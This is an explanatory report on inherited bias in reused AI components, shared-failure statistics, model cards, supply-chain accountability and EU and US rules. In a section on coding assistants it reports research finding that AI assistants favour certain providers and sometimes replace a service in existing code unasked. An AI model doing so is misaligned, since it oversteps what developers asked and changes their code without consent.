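*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image models and two language models, across groups defined by gender, race and religion. LoRA widened the gaps between groups in some cases, but in many others it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. *FairLoRA* (2024), which tested image models on GeoDE and other data, also found no consistent disadvantage. This is probably because LoRA adjusts layers throughout the network, which makes it closer to full retraining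 than to training a new last layer. However, both papers compared groups after fine-tuning, and neither planted a known bias to see whether it survived. Adapters on the largest current models may also behave differently from those tested in 2024.

Developers also save money through distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, the base of the default sentiment model, is a student of BERT. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested whether the student of a corrected teacher keeps the correction, using eight correction methods, models of five sizes and four datasets. Often it did not, and many students relied on spurious correlations more than their teachers had. The correction carried over best between models of similar size, but developers usually distil a model to make it much smaller. Starting the student from some of the teacher's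 weights helped.

*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies found changes in social bias after distillation that standard performance measures had missed. A fairness test of the teacher model is therefore poor evidence about the student's bias, even if the two are equally accurate on average.

### Which products keep the bias

The experiments differ mainly in how much of the model the researchers retrained and how much data they used, and real products differ in the same ways.

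| What the developer does | Example | Likely effect on an inherited bias |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model as it is, or only writes a prompt | A face detector from a code library, a customer-service chatbot | Stays, though a good prompt may reduce it |
| Freezes the model and trains a last layer | Robyn Speer's sentiment classifier, built on ready-made word vectors | Mostly stays, even with balanced data |
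| Retrains all layers on a few hundred examples | A small firm's image classifier | Depends heavily on who is in the new data |
| Retrains all layers on many thousands of examples | A filter for online comments | New data matters most, except for groups it leaves out |
| Distils a corrected model into a small one | A model that has to run on a phone | Correction may be lost |

In medical imaging, the risk of keeping an inherited bias can vary with how the model is fine-tuned. Salman and colleagues note that researchers commonly start from ImageNet models even for medical images, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. A hospital that trains only a new last layer on a few hundred scans would have more reason to worry about inherited bias than one that retrains the whole network on 50,000.

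Whether fine-tuning removes a bias also depends on the kind of bias. Under-representation seems the easiest to fix, because new examples supply what the base model lacked, as they did when Zambare and colleagues retrained a small BERT model to remove names from medical notes. A spurious correlation is harder to remove because the new data has to contradict it, and equal numbers from each group may not be enough, as with the biographies. Stereotypes in large language models have so far persisted through most of the ordinary training that follows pretraining.

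The default sentiment model's low score for Afghanistan may come from a spurious correlation that persisted because few of the film reviews used to fine-tune the model mentioned the country. The Wikipedia experiment makes this explanation more plausible.

Developers often have the least data about the people the base model serves worst. If a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 pictures of its existing customers and 2% of the pictures show people from a group that ImageNet also lacks, the model gets 20 pictures of that group. Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that even 20 more would help a good deal, but the company has to know which group to look for.

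## When many products share one component

If one bank's app can't detect a customer's face, the customer can try another bank. But if both apps contain the same face detector, the second will probably fail too. Testing one product at a time can't reveal this. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates. Each company's error rate is 20% whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no job offer. If no candidate is rejected twice, everyone gets at least two offers.

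### Measuring shared failure

Outcome homogenization means that many systems fail the same people more often than chance would produce. Researchers measure it as a ratio:

outcome homogenization = observed share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

Suppose three products each fail for 10% of people. If their failures are independent, all three will fail for the same person in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If every failure comes from a component they share, all three will fail for the same 10% of people, which is 100 times as many. In a city of 100,000, that would leave 10,000 people with no working product instead of 100.

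| Three products that each fail 10% of people | People whom all three fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 1 |
| No shared part, but each fails 55% of a small group and 5% of everyone else | 1.7% | 17 |
| A shared part causes about half the failures | 5.0% | 50 |
| A shared part causes all the failures | 10% | 100 |

In the second row, the small group is a tenth of the population. The products have nothing in common except that they all work badly for this group, perhaps because their makers used different datasets with the same gap. The ratio is still 17, and about 99% of the people with no working product belong to the small group. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that the products share a component.

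The ratio also depends on how accurate the products are. For three products, it can't exceed 4 if each fails half of all people, but it can reach 10,000 if each fails 1%.

### Commercial systems

Toups and colleagues looked for shared failures in an earlier audit, covering 2020 to 2022, of commercial services from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The audit tested three services on each of three tasks: reading facial expressions, recognising spoken commands and judging the sentiment of a text. In all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Five of the datasets are listed below, with ratios calculated from the published error rates.

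| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| RAFDB (facial expressions) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

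The highest ratio belongs to the dataset where the services worked best. A user would care more about the observed rate at which all three services failed. This was often about half the error rate of the best service, so when that service failed, there was roughly an even chance that both of the others failed too. However, the figures count individual pictures, recordings and texts, and a person whose command fails once can repeat it.

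When a service improved, most of its gains were on cases that at least one other service already got right. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment service reduced its errors on WAIMAI by 303. It corrected its errors on 78 texts that both other services got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change. Across all the improvements in the audit, an average of 10% of the gains were on cases where both other services failed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors that could have been fixed.

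The same researchers compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, some of them malignant. On dark skin, the models were both wrong on the same photo 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, while on light skin this happened 1.5 points less often than independence would imply. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but the overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone, so in this small test a second human opinion was about as independent for dark-skinned patients as for others.

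Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components caused any of this, because the companies reveal so little about their systems. The services may also fail together because some cases are hard. In one set of faces, each labelled by ten people, the services were more likely to fail together on pictures the labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some pictures the labellers found clear. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average.

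### Shared data and shared models

Rishi Bommasani and several of the same researchers had tested the cause more directly in 2022 by training some systems that shared a component and some that didn't. Training systems on the same data reliably made them fail the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so the people they all fail need not belong to one demographic group.

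In the 2022 study, sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects on how alike outcomes were, for both images and text, and much depended on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* points out that people often cite the study as evidence that shared pretrained models make outcomes more alike, though it did not consistently find this. The mixed result is less surprising given that whether a bias survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the method used.

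### Language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. Each question in one set had four possible answers. If two models both got a question wrong and chose at random among the three wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten possible answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

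On the second set, models from the same company agreed about 7 points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points. More accurate models also made more of the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so changing supplier gives only weak protection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a developer who used one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

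These percentages measure how often two wrong answers match, which is different from outcome homogenization. A person looking for an alternative needs a right answer, so it doesn't matter to them whether the wrong answers are identical.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how much of the overlap is surprising, since two unrelated models will fail together if both get the hard questions wrong. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the extra correlation on the four-answer questions disappeared, and in some cases the correlation became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own errors. When they included only OpenAI's models, questions that those models tended to miss together were treated as hard, and the correlation vanished. It returned as they added models from other companies. Among the more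 varied models on Hugging Face, they still found clusters that matched who had made the models and how, and concluded that some of the similarity there was real.

If every speech recogniser recognises a person's speech poorly, that person has no working product, whatever the statistical explanation. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy, because replacing a shared component helps only if another component can do better.

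It seems rare for every available model to fail the same person. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found few people whom all 50 failed, although the models were clearly similar. However, a single correct model was enough to keep a person out of that count, and few people have 50 products to choose from.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds little information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running one model answered forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones.

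### Hiring, where places are limited

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) is the first study to follow the same applicants through the algorithms of several employers. Its data came from pymetrics, which sells game-based tests. 42 of the company's models screened applicants for more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by any other that used the same model. Applicants had to send 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, when 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. In an older study of 83,000 applications to large American companies, the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce.

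According to the blog post, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were rejected from all ten, which makes the ratio at least 40. It also reports that the researchers scored 939 applicants with all 495 applicable models, and that no applicant failed every one. Some model would usually have accepted a rejected applicant, but the applicant had no way of knowing which employer used it. These figures include any justified rejections.

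Independent decisions would not necessarily be fairer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider who finally gets a job, not just who passes the first screening. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether employers share an algorithm or decide independently. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could still reasonably object if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, rather than just different ones.

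Kim and colleagues' simulated job market supports both sides. When each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview even though the firms used different language models. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. But when the researchers simulated final job offers, the people hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model also gave less advantage to people with time to apply widely. When firms shared a model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random.

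The argument about fixed numbers applies to jobs but not to most of the products in earlier sections. A speech recogniser can start working for one person without failing another, so a product that serves people its rivals fail reduces the total number of people without a working one.

### How a better tool can make decisions worse

Sharing a tool can make decisions worse overall even when the tool is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. The firms hire in random order, and each uses either its own ranking or a common one from a single supplier. If both use the common ranking, the second firm has to take the second name on it. If they rank separately, the second firm can usually hire the top name on its own list.

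Here is an invented example, with two good candidates among many unsuitable ones.

| Chance that the candidate is good | Firm's own ranking | Common ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First name | 70% | 85% |
| Second name | 30% | 35% |

With the common ranking, the two firms hire 0.85 + 0.35 = 1.20 good candidates on average. With separate rankings, the first firm hires a good candidate 70% of the time. The second firm's first choice is already taken about 25% of the time, and it hires its second choice instead, so it hires a good candidate about 53% of the time. Together they hire 1.23 good candidates on average, slightly more than with the common ranking, even though the common ranking is the better tool.

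Both firms will still choose the common ranking. If both start with their own rankings, a firm that switches alone raises its expected number of good hires from 0.61 to 0.75. Once both have switched, a firm that goes back alone lowers its expected number from 0.600 to 0.596.

The theorem needs two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first on either must be better on average than the one ranked second. The other is that a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate common ranking produces the paradox. A common ranking that is accurate enough still improves the total, so the result is a reason to check shared tools but not a general case against them. The model doesn't include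 demographic groups, and the loss it describes is in addition to any harm to people the shared ranking misjudges.

### How much developers share

Developers on Hugging Face often record which model they started from, so models can be arranged in family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these links among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Developers made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, and only two of those 18 had descendants of their own. Other trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

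Developers often list many languages for base models, but tend to list only one or a few, most often English, for models fine-tuned from them. Among models with any language listed, more than 75% have English and 4.4% have Chinese, the next most common. A model labelled English may still handle Hindi, so these labels are better evidence of which users developers had in mind than of how well the models work.

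Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also had more similar descriptions than a parent and its child did. Developers who adapt a model separately seem to change it in the same direction, so a large family may be less varied than its size suggests. The family trees miss some relationships because they include only links that developers recorded and treat two sizes of the same company's model as unrelated.

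Downloads are concentrated on very few models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, and found that 2,875 of them accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell as independent developers and online communities published more models, but concentration rose again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen became popular.

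Three groups that repackage other people's models, for example to make them run on ordinary computers, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Two companies can therefore download models with different names from different suppliers and end up with the same underlying model.

Automatic downloads distort some of these figures. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads an old model, OPT-125M, to test itself. To reduce this distortion, Longpre and colleagues often counted only downloads of models less than a year old. That removes much of the automatic traffic, but it also excludes downloads by products that still depend on an old default.

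### What coding assistants choose

Developers increasingly have AI models write their code, and those models also choose components. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) tested eight models on everyday programming tasks and on the first code for new projects, when developers choose their basic tools. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises later research, which found that language models have consistent preferences among libraries. They tend to use popular libraries and overlook less popular ones that do the same job. They also favour particular cloud providers and sometimes replace a service in existing code without being asked.

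A developer who accepts such code gets two defaults, the library the assistant picked and whatever model that library loads. If many developers ask for the same thing, they may all get the same component without comparing it with any other. These studies measured which components the assistants choose, so they don't show that the popular ones work worse for any group. A developer who has tested a component can name it in the request, but should check that the code uses it.

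### Repairing a component for everyone

One large advantage of sharing is that a single repair can help every product. In the example of three products with a shared part, suppose the part's maker fixes half of its failures. The share of people with no working product falls from 10% to 5%, even if the three companies never knew there was a problem. With separate parts, three suppliers would each have to find and fix their own fault. But 5% is still 50 times the 0.1% who would have no working product if the three failed independently, so a repair has to be nearly complete before sharing is safer.

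How far a fix spreads depends on how products get the component. If they call a supplier's online service, the supplier can update it for all of them at once, though an update can also break cases that used to work, as Amazon's did. If they use a downloaded copy, each developer has to install the new version, and many may not. The open-source projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed changed their pretrained models much less often than their code libraries, and dlib's own example still loads its older face matcher.

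Fine-tuned models are harder to repair. Correcting the base model doesn't change the copies that developers have already fine-tuned, so each developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version. In a family 40 generations deep, a correction to the first model would reach the last only after 39 successive rounds of fine-tuning, by as many as 39 developers or teams.

A company doesn't have to wait for a repair if it keeps a backup component for people the main one fails. A less accurate backup can be the better choice if its failures overlap less with the main component's. If the main component fails 10% of people, a backup that fails 8%, all within that same 10%, leaves 8% of people with no component that works for them. A backup that fails 15% independently of the main component leaves only 1.5%.

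## What developers are told about a component, and who must check it

A company that wants a backup for its main component needs to know which people each component fails for. It usually can't learn this from the code or the model file, so it depends on its own tests and the makers' documentation.

### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet is a short document in which a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 and drew up the questions for creators to answer. One question asks whether the dataset identifies groups of people, for example by age or gender, and how many of each it contains. If the creators of IJB-A, the face benchmark, had published such a count by skin type, users would have known how few darker-skinned women it included.

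A model card is a similar document about a trained model. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Developers are meant to record the model's version, its intended uses and the data they tested it on. They are also meant to list "factors", meaning groups of people or conditions that may affect the results, and to report results for single factors and for combinations. The template gives developers more leeway on training data, which "may not be possible to provide in practice".

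Here is part of a card for a hypothetical face detector. Its developers tested it on 4,000 adults, 800 of whom have darker skin, using one picture of each person.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Finding one adult's face in a webcam picture |
| Out-of-scope uses | Children, crowds, security cameras |
| Training data | 200,000 photographs from the web, skin tone not recorded |
| Test data | 4,000 webcam pictures, half of them in dim light |
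| Decision threshold | 0.7 (default) |
| Miss rate, everyone | 2.1% |
| Miss rate by skin tone | Lighter 1.0%, darker 6.5% |
| Miss rate by light | Bright 0.6%, dim 3.6% |
| Lighter skin, by light | Bright 0.5%, dim 1.5% |
| Darker skin, by light | Bright 1.0%, dim 12.0% (48 of 400 people) |

Many real cards give only the overall rate, and 2.1% looks good. The results by skin tone show the gap, but a developer needs the last row to see that it is mostly a problem in dim light. The number of people tested matters too, because three misses among 25 people would also be 12%, but the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The card should also state the threshold, because a product that uses a stricter one will have higher miss rates than those listed.

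### Inventories that a computer can read

Software companies often keep a list of the outside parts in each product, called a software bill of materials, so they can quickly find every affected product when a part turns out to have a security hole. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for these lists, now cover AI models and datasets as well as code. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a format for describing datasets so other software can find and load them.

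SPDX, CycloneDX and Croissant can all be used to record a demographic gap. SPDX has a field for a dataset's known biases, and CycloneDX can store a separate performance figure for each part of the test data. An extension to Croissant covers biases in the data and the demographics of the people who labelled it. But these fields are optional, and an empty one could mean that the creators found no bias or that they did not check for it.

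The inventories are probably more useful for tracing a component than for judging it. SPDX and CycloneDX can record a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. A renamed but unmodified copy of a face detector, like the one LibreYOLO distributes, has the same hash as the original, so a company that learned the detector had a blind spot could search all its products for that hash. Fine-tuning changes the file and its hash, so a fine-tuned model's entry also has to name the model it was made from.

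### What real cards contain

Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined on Hugging Face. Most of the models without cards had no recorded parent or descendants, so models that others build on are more likely than average to have one. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derived models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A training program can fill in its own settings and an overall accuracy figure, but it can't report who is in the developer's data unless someone has recorded that information.

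Some model cards are blank, including the one for a model fine-tuned from the default sentiment model. Its page links to the parent model, whose card warns that a country's name can change the score, but a developer has to follow the link to find out. The fine-tuned model had only eight downloads in the previous month, so it probably does little harm. Even when a parent's card is thorough, its error rates may no longer be right after fine-tuning.

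A more recent audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and how its developers evaluated it. About 60% mentioned bias or fairness, but often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard to write a program that compares the cards.

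The same researchers designed a score for how well developers document their models. Fairness and bias tests count for 3 points out of 100, so a developer could score 97 without publishing any. A high transparency score is therefore poor evidence that a card has results for each group.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) closely examines ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for popular models. All ten described the data or the results, but none explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although the original template has a section for this. One of the praised cards was for a version of the default sentiment model, so a good card evidently doesn't stop people from using a biased model.

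Mitchell and colleagues' template recommends reporting results by group but does not require it. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, proposes a "Fairness Card" that would require it. The card would also require developers to report how much results vary with the model's settings and from run to run, since a model that generates text or pictures can give a different answer each time.

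Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released large general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They found that developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining, while outsiders tested for it more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said they gave such reporting low priority unless it helped win users or a rule required it.

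Only a model's developer can say for certain what data it was trained on, though outsiders can measure its errors. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Fewer developers who reuse models can now check the training data for missing groups, so more of them have to find these gaps by testing.

### Regulated products do little better

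Medical devices are a useful comparison because a regulator reviews them before they go on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 1995 and 2023. The public summaries gave the test patients' demographic characteristics for 4.5% of the devices and mentioned an assessment of bias for 8.7%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found the patients' sex in 43.5% of the summaries and their race or ethnicity in 15.5%. Reporting appears to have improved, although the two studies may have counted differently. Even when a summary includes patient demographics, a hospital can't tell from them how well the device worked for each group.

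Studies of AI products report results by demographic group less often than they report the number of patients in each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of AI products for radiology. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 77 also gave the product's results for a group they had counted. In more than 300 studies, the researchers had recorded at least some of the data needed to compare groups but published no comparison.

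*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan and found none with results by age, sex or ethnicity. For three of them, the suppliers chose to break down the average result by scanner manufacturer, so they were clearly able to report more than an average.

### Why the check falls between companies

Even a complete card helps only if someone reads and acts on it. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but tended to see preventing it as the job of someone upstream or downstream.

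One engineer who made machine-translation demonstrations from open-source parts said his team was "not taking the full responsibility" for the framework underneath. He expected whoever used his work next to know about bias, and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further downstream, a technical lead was glad that colleagues dealt with the customers so that he didn't have to. A student building cancer-detection software knew too little about X-ray machines to recognise the limits of his images, and a datasheet would probably not have helped him much.

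Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from parts so that nobody has to understand how all of them work. Programmers value modularity because it lets them ignore what is inside a part, but this means they can overlook its blind spots. Faults can also come from combining parts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that some risks appear only when a customer starts using the finished system. A face detector that works on passport photographs and a camera that works in daylight may fail together at a badly lit checkpoint, even though neither supplier's tests showed a problem.

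The interviews can't show how often companies skip a check, because there were only 27, 26 of them with men, and the researchers found some participants through people they knew. But several participants described things that made them or their employers pay attention. Nearly half mentioned privacy law or similar rules, and one company cancelled a contract after press reports about how the customer was using its software. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, suggests either stating more clearly who does which check or strengthening the links between the people who make the parts.

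### The open-source maintainer's side

People who publish free components have better reasons than most for leaving the checks to others. Many are unpaid, and anyone can download their work without telling them, so they may not know whether a face detector is being used in a photo album or an exam. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said, "Can't control what people do", although another wanted to know where his software was used and for what. A proper test also needs reliably labeled pictures of many people who have given consent, which few volunteers have the resources to collect.

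Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, offer the software "as is", with no warranty, and disclaim liability for damage. Without these terms, a hobbyist could face a claim from a company that had built a profitable product on free code, and many hobbyists would probably stop publishing.

These arguments are good reasons not to make volunteers test everything, but much weaker reasons for a maintainer to leave a known fault undocumented. Davis King acknowledged in a comment thread that the data behind dlib's face matcher was skewed, and copying that comment into the documentation would have taken minutes. Many free components also come from large companies that can afford to test them.

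A licence is an agreement between the maintainer and whoever downloads the software. A student locked out by exam software never agreed to the licence, so it generally doesn't protect the company that sold the exam software from her complaint.

Some AI licences also forbid certain uses, but those terms can disappear as developers adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires developers to pass on its terms. Yet when the licence on a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict how a model is used. A developer should therefore check the licences of a model's ancestors as well as its own.

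### Who must check under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts most of the responsibility on the "provider". Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system, such as a university.

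The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or monitors students for cheating in exams. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. Software that only confirms that users are who they claim to be doesn't count as high-risk biometrics. A bank's face login could therefore have a large blind spot without breaking this rule, though it might break discrimination law.

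None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Systems on sale before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a new face detector counts as a significant change, the exemption could give a company a reason to keep its old one.

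The table shows how the duties would fall on the people behind an exam product.

| Who | Example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a free component | Volunteers who publish a face detector | No duty to help the product's provider |
| Maker of a paid component | A company that licenses a face detector | Agree in writing what information, access and help to give |
| Provider | The exam software company | Check the data for bias and show that the product meets the rules |
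| Deployer | The university | Follow the instructions and monitor how the system works |

The exemption for free components does not cover general-purpose models, such as large language models. It also doesn't exempt a company that sells a finished high-risk product, even if the whole product is open-source. The Act encourages makers of free components to publish model cards but does not require it. The exam company is therefore responsible for data quality even if nobody has published the training data for the detector it downloaded. It can test the detector on its own users, but it isn't obvious how it could check the training data.

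When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, another rule requires the original provider to supply documentation and access for testing, and to disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a developer should look for such a statement before building on the system. A supplier that has never compared results across demographic groups also has no known gap to disclose. The 2026 amendments made breaches of either supplier rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

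Bodies that enforce equality law can also request a provider's documentation through the national authority that supervises the market. The Dutch human rights institute lacked this kind of evidence when it first considered Robin Pocornie's complaint about exam software.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a tester has to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

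The AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when they needed it to find and correct bias. Since July 2026, Article 4a has extended this exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission wanted to allow such use whenever it was necessary, but lawmakers kept the tougher test of "strict necessity". A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit who can see the sensitive data, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

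The company can't share the data with anyone else either, which matters when the fault is in a borrowed component. Suppose an exam company uses this exception to label students' webcam pictures by ethnicity and finds that its face detector misses Black students more often. It can't send the labelled pictures to the detector's maker for retraining, although it could presumably send the error rates. It may also have to collect new data to test the next version. Explicit consent from paid volunteers is a separate legal basis and may be more practical.

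Outside high-risk uses, Article 4a permits companies to look for bias but states that it creates no obligation to do so.

### When the buyer has to answer for a bought tool

Some rules outside the EU make the organisation that uses a tool responsible for checking it. In 2020, the Court of Appeal in London ruled for Ed Bridges, who had sued South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition. British equality law requires public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups, and they cannot pass this duty on to a supplier. The court held that the police had failed in this duty because they had never checked, themselves or through an independent expert, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police had bought the software, and its maker would not reveal the training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

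The court found that the police should have tried to learn whether the software was biased, not that it was biased. This is stricter than the approach in the Pocornie case, where the Dutch institute accepted that the university had relied on information from its supplier.

New York City has enforced a more specific rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may not use software that largely determines who gets hired or promoted unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and racial group, including combinations such as Black women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

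The New York rule has some large gaps. It covers selection rates but not errors, so it would not reveal software that selected equal shares of two groups but judged one of them much less accurately. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although blind spots are hardest to notice in groups that small. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit of pooled data from several companies, whose applicants may be quite different from their own.

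### What a buyer can ask for in a contract

A buyer doesn't have to wait for a law. It can make the following terms a condition of the purchase.

| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Error rates by group, with the number of people tested and the threshold | An average that hides a group |
| The name and version of every pretrained model in the product, and of its parents | A backup that turns out to contain the same model |
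| Notice before the supplier changes a model | An update that fails people the old version served |
| Permission to test the product and publish the results | An audit that only customers can read |
| A deadline for fixing a gap above an agreed size, and a right to leave | A known fault that nobody repairs |

If an agreement sets no minimum sample size, a supplier can easily keep a promise of "no significant bias" by testing only a few people. A limit such as "a miss rate below 2% in every group, measured on at least 1,000 people from each" is much harder to meet by chance.

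A hospital chain or a government can probably get such terms, but a small school may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Schools could negotiate together or share the cost of one test. If the component is free, there is usually no seller to sign a contract, so the buyer or the company that built the product has to do the testing.

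## How to test a component before release

Suppose a chain of gyms wants members to open the door by looking at a tablet. Its developers have downloaded a face detector and a face matcher, both with good benchmark scores, and the system launches in a few months.

### Parts, people and conditions

The developers should first list every ready-made part of the product, with its version and settings. For the gym, that means the detector, the matcher, the matcher's default threshold and the tablet's camera. If members later have trouble getting in, the developers can check which part has changed.

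Developers should write down who will use the product and in what conditions. Users may be 18 or 80, may wear glasses or headscarves, and may arrive on a winter evening with a street lamp behind them. Developers have to test combinations of people and conditions, including users of every skin tone both by day and at night.

It's best for developers to list the demographic groups they will compare before seeing any results. If they make 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when there are no real differences. With a list written in advance, they can correct for the number of comparisons, and nobody can quietly drop a group for which the component performed badly.

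### Choosing a measure

For a disaggregated evaluation, the developers have to decide which errors to count in each group. In a face-recognition entry system, a member is locked out if the detector misses her face or the matcher fails to recognise her. If the matcher mistakes a stranger for a member, the stranger gets in. These errors harm different people, and a single accuracy figure would combine them.

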